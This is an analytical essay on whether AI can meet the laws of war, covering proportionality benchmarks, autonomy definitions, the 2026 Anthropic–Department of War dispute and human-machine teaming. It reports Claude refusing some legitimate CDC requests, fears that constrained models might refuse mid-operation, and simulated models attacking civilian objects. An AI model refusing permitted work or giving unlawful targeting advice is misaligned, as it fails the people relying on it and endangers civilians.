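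Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought engineers could build legal restraint into a weapon. His "ethical governor" would check every attack in two steps. It would first determine whether the law or the rules of engagement forbade the attack, for example because the target was a civilian. The weapon would hold its fire if they did, or if its orders did not require the attack. Otherwise, the governor would estimate the chance of success and the likely harm to civilians. It would allow the weapon to fire only if the attack kept that harm to a minimum, given the military need to hit the target.

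The governor depends on the information it receives. If the system mistakes two children with toys for two gunmen in its camera images, both steps may approve an unlawful attack. Arkin admitted that it was too early to say whether the scheme would work.

Arkin also had a better argument, which does not require a machine to judge anyone's intentions. As Reason's *Killer Robots* describes it, a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire whenever it is in doubt. An army can replace a robot, but a soldier who waits to find out whether a gun is real may die. Robots also do not act out of anger, fear or fatigue. A footnote in *Losing Humanity* describes a case that seems to support him. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians, and Pentagon investigators thought crew stress might have contributed.

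However, a robot cannot always wait. One that guards a convoy has people to protect, and an enemy who learns that robots hesitate will exploit this. Commanders with few robots may not want to sacrifice them. Human Rights Watch also pointed out that a soldier might spare a child who was pointing a real gun, even where the law allowed him to shoot. But the law does not require such mercy, so a machine without it could still obey the law.

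### The lawyers' replies

Several lawyers answered that legality depends on how people use a weapon. Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College pointed out that not every battlefield contains civilians. He and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, argued that human commanders would still judge proportionality, though sometimes earlier than usual, when they sent the weapon out. Schmitt thought machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future, but he saw no theoretical barrier to programming them to do so.

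Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, divided proportionality into the technical problem of predicting harm to civilians and the ethical problem of deciding how much weight each consideration deserves. This division weakens the claim that nobody can program proportionality, because a commander could settle the ethical problem in advance instead of leaving it to the machine. For example, the commander could set a weapon not to strike if it detects anyone within 50 metres of the target.

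Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, argued in 2014 that autonomous weapons might improve respect for the law, since robots feel no hatred or fear and only human beings can choose to commit crimes. He said this would hold only if machines could gather and apply the information that the law requires.

Human Rights Watch replied that deciding to send out a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack, because the situation may change in between. It also doubted that armies would use the weapons only where it was safe to do so. Defenders of cluster bombs argued that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert, but armies then used them widely in populated areas.

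Which side is right depends largely on how long the weapon operates and over how large an area. A commander can predict fairly well what a weapon will encounter if it is sent against a warship for ten minutes, but not if it circles over a city for ten hours. The lawyers therefore have a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons could never be lawful, but a much weaker answer when the claim is limited to weapons that hunt for people in cities.

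An imperfect machine may also be better than the alternative. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay by the physicist Mark Gubrud, who supported a ban, describes a hypothetical missile that breaks off its attack when it detects people near the target. Even if it sometimes failed to detect them, it would be an improvement on a missile that did not check for people at all.

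### Perception and error rates in real targeting

Software can recognise some things that the law protects. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard program finding the red crosses on a field hospital's tents and trucks. The paper describes related tasks, such as recognising people who are surrendering, as ranging from easy to difficult "but not impossible". But the 2012 claim was about people without uniforms or other markings, so finding red crosses does not refute it.

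Programs that recognise vehicles have done worse in the field than in tests, and programs that recognise people may too. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that no binding standards govern how armed forces test their AI systems.

Armed forces publish almost nothing about their error rates. The best-known figure comes from the magazine +972, which reported in 2024 on Lavender, an Israeli program that marked residents of Gaza as suspected militants. According to its sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even if the figure is right, it measures only whether people belonged to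 an armed group according to the army's own information, not what they were doing or who was with them when a bomb fell. People approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon.

An accuracy figure can also mislead when fighters are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people are in a market, 20 of them are fighters, and a machine classifies each person correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will mark 19 of the fighters as targets, but also 49 of the 980 civilians, so 72 per cent of its targets will be civilians. The same machine would do far less harm at a camp where nearly everyone was a fighter.

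### Understanding intentions

The best recent evidence on whether AI can infer intentions comes from everyday scenes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 AI models on 522 images and short videos, with questions about things that viewers have to infer, such as why a person stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1 per cent correctly, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra, answered 53.6 per cent correctly. On questions about intentions, beliefs and social roles, people scored 89.1 per cent and the same model scored 46.1 per cent.

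That is a large gap, but the model's score refutes the claim that a machine must have emotions to judge intentions. The model relied on the pictures as well as the wording of the questions, because its score on the social questions fell to 4.8 per cent when the researchers removed the pictures. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-sol, had scored 27.3 per cent on the social questions, so the gap may not last long.

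About half of the models' mistakes in this test were errors of perception, such as missing a decisive detail or misidentifying a person, and only 5 per cent were errors of logic. If the same is true in war, a machine may misjudge the mother mainly because it fails to recognise that the guns are toys.

Other researchers train programs to read intentions. *IntentVLM* (2026) uses two models that learn from videos filmed from a robot's point of view. One suggests what a person may be trying to do, and the other chooses among the suggestions. The system did better than ordinary video models. In *IntentQA*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) stress how much a person's intention depends on context. Someone who points at a cup may want water at a dinner table but want the cup washed beside a full sink. They also warn that programs can score well by exploiting patterns in the questions, so they retest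 the programs with slightly altered questions.

None of this shows how a machine would compare with a soldier. Guo and colleagues kept only questions whose answers every reviewer agreed on, whereas soldiers at a checkpoint seldom all agree. Nobody in the videos was trying to deceive the viewer. People also do much worse in war than the 93 per cent they scored on the test suggests. In August 2021 an American drone team followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for hours, apparently mistook his water containers for explosives, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

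### Judging proportionality

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 written scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. When a legal constraint applied, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, gave lawful advice 92.0 per cent of the time, and the worst, the small model Llama-3.2-3B, did so 31.0 per cent of the time. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total. Models usually erred because they failed to identify that a rule applied.

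The small models matter because a drone that has lost its radio link must rely on the computer it carries. When the researchers compressed Llama-3.2-3B to run on weaker hardware, its compliance fell to 7.5 per cent. It still took 17 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, well over the researchers' limit of five. The large models are much better, but they run in data centres that a drone may not be able to reach.

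Even a score of 92 per cent does not show that a model can judge proportionality as the law requires. The written scenarios gave the models facts that a weapon would have to detect, such as the presence of a hospital. Three of the nine models tested also graded the answers, using checklists that legal experts had drawn up from the rule. No human officers answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether a commander would score higher or lower.

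An earlier experiment produced worse results but is harder to interpret. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three older models. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. These rates don't measure whether the models could recognise civilian objects, because a model may correctly identify a building as civilian and still attack it. Drinkall also did not grade the models against correct answers, because military decisions seldom have just one.

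A fairer test of whether machines can meet the reasonable-commander standard would give them and human officers the same raw footage and the same time to decide. Some cases would involve an enemy trying to fool them. Experienced commanders would then judge the decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them. To test distinction between fighters and civilians, the testers would also need to know who in the footage was a fighter, which armies often cannot establish even after an attack. No public test comes close to meeting these conditions.

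| Claim | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sensors cannot tell civilians from fighters without uniforms | Untested in public under combat conditions |
| A machine without emotions cannot judge intentions | Overturned |
| A machine cannot judge intentions as well as people can | Still standing for everyday scenes, untested in combat |
| Nobody can program a machine to judge proportionality | Untested against the standard of the reasonable commander |
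| No fully autonomous weapon could obey the laws of war | Probably wrong where there are no civilians, untested in cities |

Some critics object to machines judging proportionality for a different reason. They say the law requires common sense and good faith, and that a machine cannot have good faith whatever it decides. No test result could refute this, so it isn't really a claim about how well AI performs.

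### Dignity, accountability and human control

Some supporters of a ban thought from the beginning that the case for one should not depend on what AI cannot do. The political scientist Charli Carpenter welcomed *Losing Humanity* on the blog Duck of Minerva the day it came out. A commenter called Mark, almost certainly Gubrud, replied that the report was full of unsupported assertions about what machines could not do. He called this "a weak foundation" for a ban and asked how well soldiers usually understand intentions. In his essay for ICRAC, Gubrud argued that if unreliable technology were the main worry, the remedy would be to regulate the weapons and introduce them slowly until they were good enough.

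Rosert and Sauer (2019) argued in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that if the objection to autonomous weapons is that they cannot tell civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once they can. This objection had worked well against landmines and cluster bombs, but AI, unlike an ordinary landmine, gets better at telling a soldier from a child. Rosert and Sauer wanted the campaign against autonomous weapons to put human dignity first.

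By then the campaign was already moving toward moral objections. In 2014 Goose wrote in Ethik und Militär that the moral objection was "perhaps the most powerful". He conceded that there was no proof that technology could not solve the legal problems, but said there was also no proof that it could. He concluded that governments should act as a precaution, which is a more defensible position than claiming to know that the machines would fail. In April 2016, according to Reason, Human Rights Watch listed protecting dignity first among its reasons for requiring human control, ahead of obeying the law and accountability. In 2023 Sharkey told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the key factor for him was delegating the decision to kill.

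Critics of autonomous weapons were making these arguments before the campaign's technical claims began to look weaker. ICRAC's Berlin Statement of 2010 called it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force and required at least one person to be responsible for each such decision. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studied military robots, appealed to "human morality, dignity, justice, and law" in 2012 (quoted in Kahn 2022). *Losing Humanity* itself had a chapter on accountability and also discussed compassion and public conscience.

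The order of the arguments changed, and the original order seems to have been partly tactical. Carpenter wrote that Human Rights Watch had focused on the protection of civilians, the issue most likely to persuade armed forces and specialists in the laws of war. In a reply to Mark, she explained that experienced campaigners often choose the argument that will work best on a particular audience. So Human Rights Watch's support for a ban probably never depended on the claim about AI's limits. That claim may well have been decisive for a government that joined the campaign only because it believed the weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians.

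Some of the other arguments also weaken as technology improves. The accountability argument was that it would be unfair to blame a commander for a robot's acts that he could neither predict nor prevent, and pointless to punish the robot. If weapons become more predictable, it becomes fairer to blame the commander. Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposed holding commanders responsible under a special command whose officers would know the weapons' limits. Human control also depends partly on technology. Moyes told the Lords that users must understand what will make a weapon fire, and he wanted to prohibit weapons that keep learning what to target after launch.

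The argument from dignity depends least on what machines can do, but people disagree about what dignity requires. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) traces one version of the argument to Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object, and notes that some states had taken up the argument in Geneva. Critics can reply that killing people with a shell fired by a human crew who never see them is not obviously more respectful than killing them with an autonomous weapon.

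This objection, at least, would still apply if the machines improved. Moyes objected to machines "processing" people for death, and a more accurate gun would still do that. The Lords asked him whether he would still ban guns that automatically shot invading troops on the Korean border if North Korea had the same guns. He said he thought so, although he accepted that they would be militarily useful.

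## Claims that the weapons do not exist yet or are not reliable enough yet

Some governments have avoided the argument over the laws of war by saying that autonomous weapons do not exist yet. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in such weapons, saying the technology was not reliable enough yet. Both claims are about the present, so a later invention cannot show that they were wrong when they were made. But they eventually stop being true, and usually nobody knows when that will happen.

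Claims that something does not exist are also unusually sensitive to definitions. One example is enough to refute them, so the dispute is about what counts as an example. A speaker with a strict enough definition can truthfully deny for decades that the thing exists.

### The British definition

In March 2011 a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows a set of rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose its own course of action. The ministry said such a system would in effect be self-aware. A machine with very complicated rules still counted as automated unless it could understand a situation as well as a human.

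Nobody had such a machine in 2011 or knew how to build one. In 2017 the ministry kept the definition in a new publication. It wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely in the near future, and that Britain did not intend to develop them.

This promise required Britain to give up very little. For example, the Royal Air Force has had the Brimstone missile since 2005. In one mode, the crew fires it towards an area, where its radar searches for armoured vehicles and picks one to hit. Brimstone is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, but under the British definition it was only automated, as was any future drone that hunted people by following rules.

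The distinction had some merit, because commanders need to know whether they can predict what a machine will do. But it fits neural networks badly. A drone that relied on one could be unpredictable without having anything close to human understanding.

Two committees of the House of Lords objected. In April 2018 the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. Its members thought this limited Britain's influence in international talks and asked the government to agree new wording with military and AI experts within eight months. The government replied in June that it had no plans to change the definition.

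The second committee, on AI in weapon systems, reported in December 2023. By then the government had stopped using the old definition without adopting a new one, which surprised the members. They recommended a definition close to the usual one. The government declined in February 2024, mainly because it thought a fixed definition might soon become outdated and could hinder negotiations. It still said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and would not develop them, but without a definition it is hard to say what would break that promise.

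AI also seems closer to meeting the 2011 standard than it once did. AI agents now take a goal in ordinary English, plan the steps and choose between alternatives. Whether they understand the goal is debatable, but a ministry that still used the 2011 definition could no longer be sure that it would give up nothing by keeping its promise.

### Other states in Geneva

France and China also had demanding definitions. In 2016 France told the Geneva meetings that lethal autonomous weapons were future systems with no human supervision, not even a communications link to the chain of command. In 2018 China listed five characteristics of such weapons, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could learn by themselves in ways that exceeded human expectations. The same month, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. A ban with this definition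 would have restricted almost nothing, because few generals would want a weapon they could not stop.

The United States had used a much lower standard for what counts as an autonomous weapon since 2012, when a Pentagon directive adopted what is now the usual definition. Using that standard did not commit it to supporting a ban, and it opposed one.

States and campaigners also drew opposite conclusions from the claim that the weapons did not exist. Human Rights Watch used it in 2012 to argue that there was still time for a preventive ban. In 2017 Russia said that the lack of "working samples" was the main problem in the discussion, and that it was too early for a ban or other restrictions. Which conclusion is right depends on how hard it would be to get rid of the weapons once armies had them.

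### Loitering munitions and Libya

The best evidence against the claim that autonomous weapons did not exist is the loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radars, was in service in the 1990s, so by the usual definition the claim was already false when it was first made in Geneva.

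It is harder to establish whether such a weapon has hunted people. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli the year before. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors, and wrote that the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. Many newspapers concluded that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time.

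The panel had not established that. It described no particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, and it did not say that the drone had killed anybody. Its task was to monitor an arms embargo, so it needed to establish that the drone was in Libya, not which mode it was in. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, although its advertising had described both manual and autonomous operation. The report is good evidence that a weapon advertised as autonomous had reached a war zone, but weak evidence that anyone used it autonomously.

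### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, radio jamming has pushed both sides towards autonomy. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by watching video from its camera. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped too low for its signal to reach the pilot. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers until impact. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that terminal guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

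A person still chooses the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons by the usual definition. They are closer to an anti-tank missile that a soldier locks on to a tank before firing.

A few systems seem to have gone further. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out some attacks without an operator. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets using an onboard computer. These accounts come from a manufacturer and a wartime enemy, and outsiders can seldom check them because a drone's wreckage does not show whether a person or software chose the target. An army could probably hide its use of autonomous weapons for a long time.

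| Definition | Harpy that finds a radar | Drone that steers to a target its pilot marked | Drone that finds and picks its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects and attacks without further human action (US, 2012) | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Understands higher-level intent (UK, 2011) | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Cannot be stopped and learns beyond human expectations, among other things (China, 2018) | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Only if it also meets these conditions |

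The claim that the weapons do not exist is therefore wrong under the American definition, but it was still defensible under the other two definitions when the governments adopted them.

### Anthropic's claim about reliability

Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, disagreed about weapons that AI companies' most advanced models might control. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

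In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defended the restriction on surveillance mainly on moral grounds, calling such surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", included a claim about what AI could do. He wrote on 26 February that today's frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power these weapons, and that the weapons needed proper oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today".

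Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted. He also described the weapons used in Ukraine as partially autonomous and vital to the defence of democracy.

Amodei's claim names a task, a type of machine and a date, but he did not say how reliable a system would have to be. The claim is about frontier AI, so the Harpy does not refute it, and neither would a drone with a small program for recognising tanks. It covers competitors' models as well as Claude, since a later statement that TechCentral.ie quoted also refers to "today's frontier AI models".

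### The department's answer

The department did not argue that Claude was reliable enough. According to the district court, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. In January he had ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

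The department's main argument was about who decides. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that "military authority and operational control" belonged to the president and the department. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

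This argument has merit. Unlike a company's chief executive, a president who uses a weapon recklessly can be voted out of office. The department also has its own rules for testing and approving autonomous weapons, so permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose would not have immediately put it in control of missiles.

Anthropic's best answer was that a supplier knows its product's faults. Amodei told the department in January that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Anthropic's terms prohibited the use outright, whereas a tyre company only tells drivers how fast they can safely go, and a driver who ignores the rating breaks no contract. To justify a prohibition, the company has to explain why the customer should not be free to take the risk, and danger to civilians is a better reason than danger to the customer's own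 soldiers.

### The measures and the lawsuits

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the department was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

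Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

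Michael had also written the memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

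Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

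The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever their motive. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the department could not keep using old versions "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

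On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The department did not wait for the outcome; Vincent (2026) reported in September that its classified work would soon be on other companies' models (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

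Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon, so neither the appeals court's ruling nor Lin's shows whether Anthropic's claim about reliability is correct.

### The evidence each side offered

Amodei's statement includes no error rates and describes no tests. In his emails to the department, he said the company's view came from training and testing Claude. The company may well have had results it could not publish, but outsiders cannot check them.

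The department offered no evidence that frontier models could choose targets reliably, although it was well placed to collect some. According to Lin, the department and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Lin's account of the facts includes no results from these tests.

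The closest public evidence weakly supports Anthropic's claim. In the WARBENCH test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave unlawful advice in 8 per cent of the relevant cases, which most officers would probably consider too many for a weapon that fires by itself. But the model was answering written questions, not controlling a weapon.

The department had its own worry about reliability, that Claude might refuse to work. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court's majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. The one real example of unwanted refusals came in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The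 department used a separate version for national security work, and the monitoring safeguard on that version could not block anything.

The company worried that a weapon would fire when it should not, and the department worried that one would fail when soldiers needed it. Engineers can often reduce one error by accepting more of the other. For example, a drone that attacks only when it is 99 per cent sure will spare more civilians than one that attacks at 80 per cent, but it will let more enemy tanks escape. A useful test of reliability would have to count both errors, and somebody would have to decide how many of one to accept to avoid the other.

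### What would count as reliable enough

No single reliability threshold would suit every weapon, since mistakes do far more harm in a town than over an empty sea. One reasonable standard is the performance of trained soldiers doing the same task. An advocate of stricter rules could ask for a higher one, because a fault in one model might affect thousands of weapons at once.

Proving that a machine meets even a moderate standard takes many trials. Suppose that the standard is fewer than one wrongful attack in 1,000 decisions. A machine that failed exactly that often would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a mistake:

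(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row with no wrongful attack to be 95 per cent confident that the machine was better than a standard of one wrongful attack in 1,000. For a standard of one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000.

Anthropic replaces a deployed Claude with a newly trained model instead of updating it like ordinary software, so the old model's results, good or bad, are only indirect evidence about the new one. Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, on 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Amodei's statement. Even if the statement was entirely true of the models of February, it was not evidence about Mythos.

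### If a model passes

If a future model met an agreed standard and the guardrails existed, the reasons Amodei gave in February for withholding it from autonomous weapons would no longer apply. Anthropic would then have to allow the use or defend the restriction on other grounds. By its own account, Anthropic might allow the use, since it offered to help make the weapons reliable.

The company also has reasons besides unreliability to want limits on autonomous weapons. In an essay in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" around the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". That danger grows as the weapons improve, because a ruler with reliable autonomous weapons needs fewer soldiers who might refuse an order. Someone who holds this view should still want limits after a model has passed every test, though the limits might concern who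 controls the weapons rather than whether they exist.

The contract restriction did not distinguish between these reasons. It could have been set to expire when a model passed a named test, which would have given the department a target to work towards. Alternatively, it could have explicitly ruled out some uses however well the models performed, and the department would have known that better engineering would not end the disagreement.

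The department's position has a different weakness, which is that it gives no assurance that Claude is fit for any particular weapon. Its claim that officials, not suppliers, should decide holds whether or not Claude is reliable, so no advance in AI can undermine it. But the department would still have to show with tests that a model was fit for a given weapon, whichever company supplied it.

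## Claims that humans working with machines will beat machines alone

Anthropic objected in 2026 to weapons with no human in the loop. One common argument for keeping a human there is that it improves accuracy. The machine supposedly lacks something a person can supply, such as the ability to notice the unexpected, so the two together will outperform either alone. Researchers call this complementarity. It is a claim about a limit of AI, because a person can improve the machine's results only by adding something it lacks.

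Testing the claim takes three measurements: the person alone, the machine alone and the pair. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of research on chess, separates two results that are easy to confuse. Augmentation means that the pair beats the person. Synergy means that the pair beats whichever of the two is better alone:

synergy = score of the pair − the higher of the two separate scores

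Suppose a doctor scores 60, a program scores 80 and the pair scores 75. The program has raised the doctor's score by 15 points, but the synergy is minus 5 because the pair scores 5 points below the program alone. A hospital that compared only doctors with and without the program would report a success, although its patients would do better with the program alone.

### From the 1960s to the Third Offset

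The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who soon afterwards ran ARPA's computing office, argued for a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals and ask the questions, and computers would do the routine work. Licklider expected this to be temporary. He cited an Air Force estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or 500. Dreyfus, who also favoured partnership, predicted that a chess player who could use a machine to count out moves would be "a formidable opponent".

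Half a century later, Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, used chess to explain the Third Offset Strategy. The Pentagon feared that China and Russia were catching up in guided missiles. It had twice before used technology to offset an enemy's strength, with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision weapons from the 1970s. The third offset would rely on AI. RAND (2021), a history of the strategy from 2014 to 2018, describes Work as the most important official behind it.

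His wording varied. On 8 April 2015, according to a Department of Defense transcript, he told an audience at the Army War College that a man and a machine together "always beats the machine and always beats the man". He credited this to *Average Is Over*, a book by the economist Tyler Cowen, and proposed "three-play combat" on the same model. Cowen wrote about freestyle chess, in which players may use any help they like, so "three-play" is probably a mishearing of "freestyle". In London that September, Defense News' *human machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy* (2015) quoted him as saying, without naming a tournament, that the pair would routinely beat either alone "in 70 percent of the time".

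By November he was citing a $20,000 chess tournament in 2005, which two amateurs with three personal computers had won against grandmasters and supercomputers (Department of Defense, transcript of the *Reagan Defense Forum*). Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, noted that people also called the idea "centaur warfighting", after chess players' name for a team of a human and a computer.

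### What the claim supported

In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work at the CNAS Inaugural National Security Forum* (2015), Work listed five components of the strategy: learning machines, human-machine collaboration in decisions, devices that assist soldiers, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons. His examples included the F-35 pilot's helmet, which displays information that the aircraft's computers have sorted, and Apache helicopters that work with Gray Eagle drones. He expected the next budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations to test the "hypothesis" behind the five components. He used the word "hypothesis" again in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016).

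Much of this did not depend on humans and machines working better together than machines alone. Work wanted machines to act by themselves against incoming missiles and cyberattacks, because people are too slow. But he also argued that America's main advantage was its people. He predicted that authoritarian states would distrust their own people, automate fully, and lose to Americans working with machines. If a human partner adds nothing, that prediction fails, and the side that automated fully may win.

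Work later drew a less comforting lesson from chess. Acquisition Talk's *Human-machine teaming and the future of Great Power Competition* (2021) quotes him as saying that people without combat experience but with better processes, by which he meant algorithms, would defeat experienced people with worse ones. If so, the United States would gain much less from its forces' experience, which he said it counted among its main advantages.

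### How the human contribution to chess shrank

Cowen's book had warned that programs might soon be so good that a human partner would no longer help. He returned to the subject in a 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *What are humans still good for*, 17 months before Work's first speech.

According to Cowen, a human partner could point the program towards promising lines of play, notice where two programs disagreed and make them search deeper, manage the clock, or set a trap for an opponent whose prepared openings were known. Most of these tasks became harder as programs improved. The human also needed time. Players on a computer chess forum thought people still helped when they had a day for each move, but some thought they no longer did in 90-minute games. In games lasting a minute or less, people had added nothing for some time.

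Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported that after 18 of the tournament's 29 rounds, teams of humans and programs had played 96 games against unaided programs. The teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, which is 56 per cent of the points. They had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of those games, and scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black. Averaging those two figures to correct for the extra games with White gives about 54 per cent. The human partners still helped a little, but the teams lost some games, so Work's "always" was already false when he used the word.

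In 2017 an unaided program won a large freestyle tournament, and the best human and computer team came third. Edwards (2023) wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that strong correspondence events were regularly ending without a single win, although this form of chess should suit human partners best because players may use engines and have days to think. He had just become world champion with two wins, one of them due to a clerical error. He thought people's main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring in positions with locked pawns. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, put the share of draws at around 98 per cent in many tournaments.

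Those games were between teams of people and engines, so they do not compare a team with an engine alone. But if people still contributed much, the team with the better human player should win more than one game in fifty.

A weaker partner may still improve a team's play. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Leela, a superhuman chess engine, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, and found considerable potential for the pair to beat either one alone. However, a network trained to choose which program to follow on each move did so better than a chess expert. The experiment therefore supports combining different sources of advice more than putting a person in charge of them.

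Military writers kept citing the 2005 tournament anyway. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) applied it to military AI five years after an engine had won the freestyle event. Acquisition Talk acknowledged that engines now outperformed teams, but argued that Work's conclusion would survive because war is much more open-ended than chess. That may be true, but if chess is too unlike war for the engines' later success to count against Work's conclusion, the amateurs' victory in 2005 doesn't support it either.

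Lindsay (2023) makes a better argument for complementarity in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He points out that AI depends on plentiful data and practice, while war is rare and confusing. He also argues that automating one task can make related tasks more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. This is a good reason to expect armies to keep needing people, but it does not show that a person improves a particular decision that a machine can already make.

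### Air combat

On 20 August 2020, a program by Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights staged by DARPA. The program had already beaten seven other entries.

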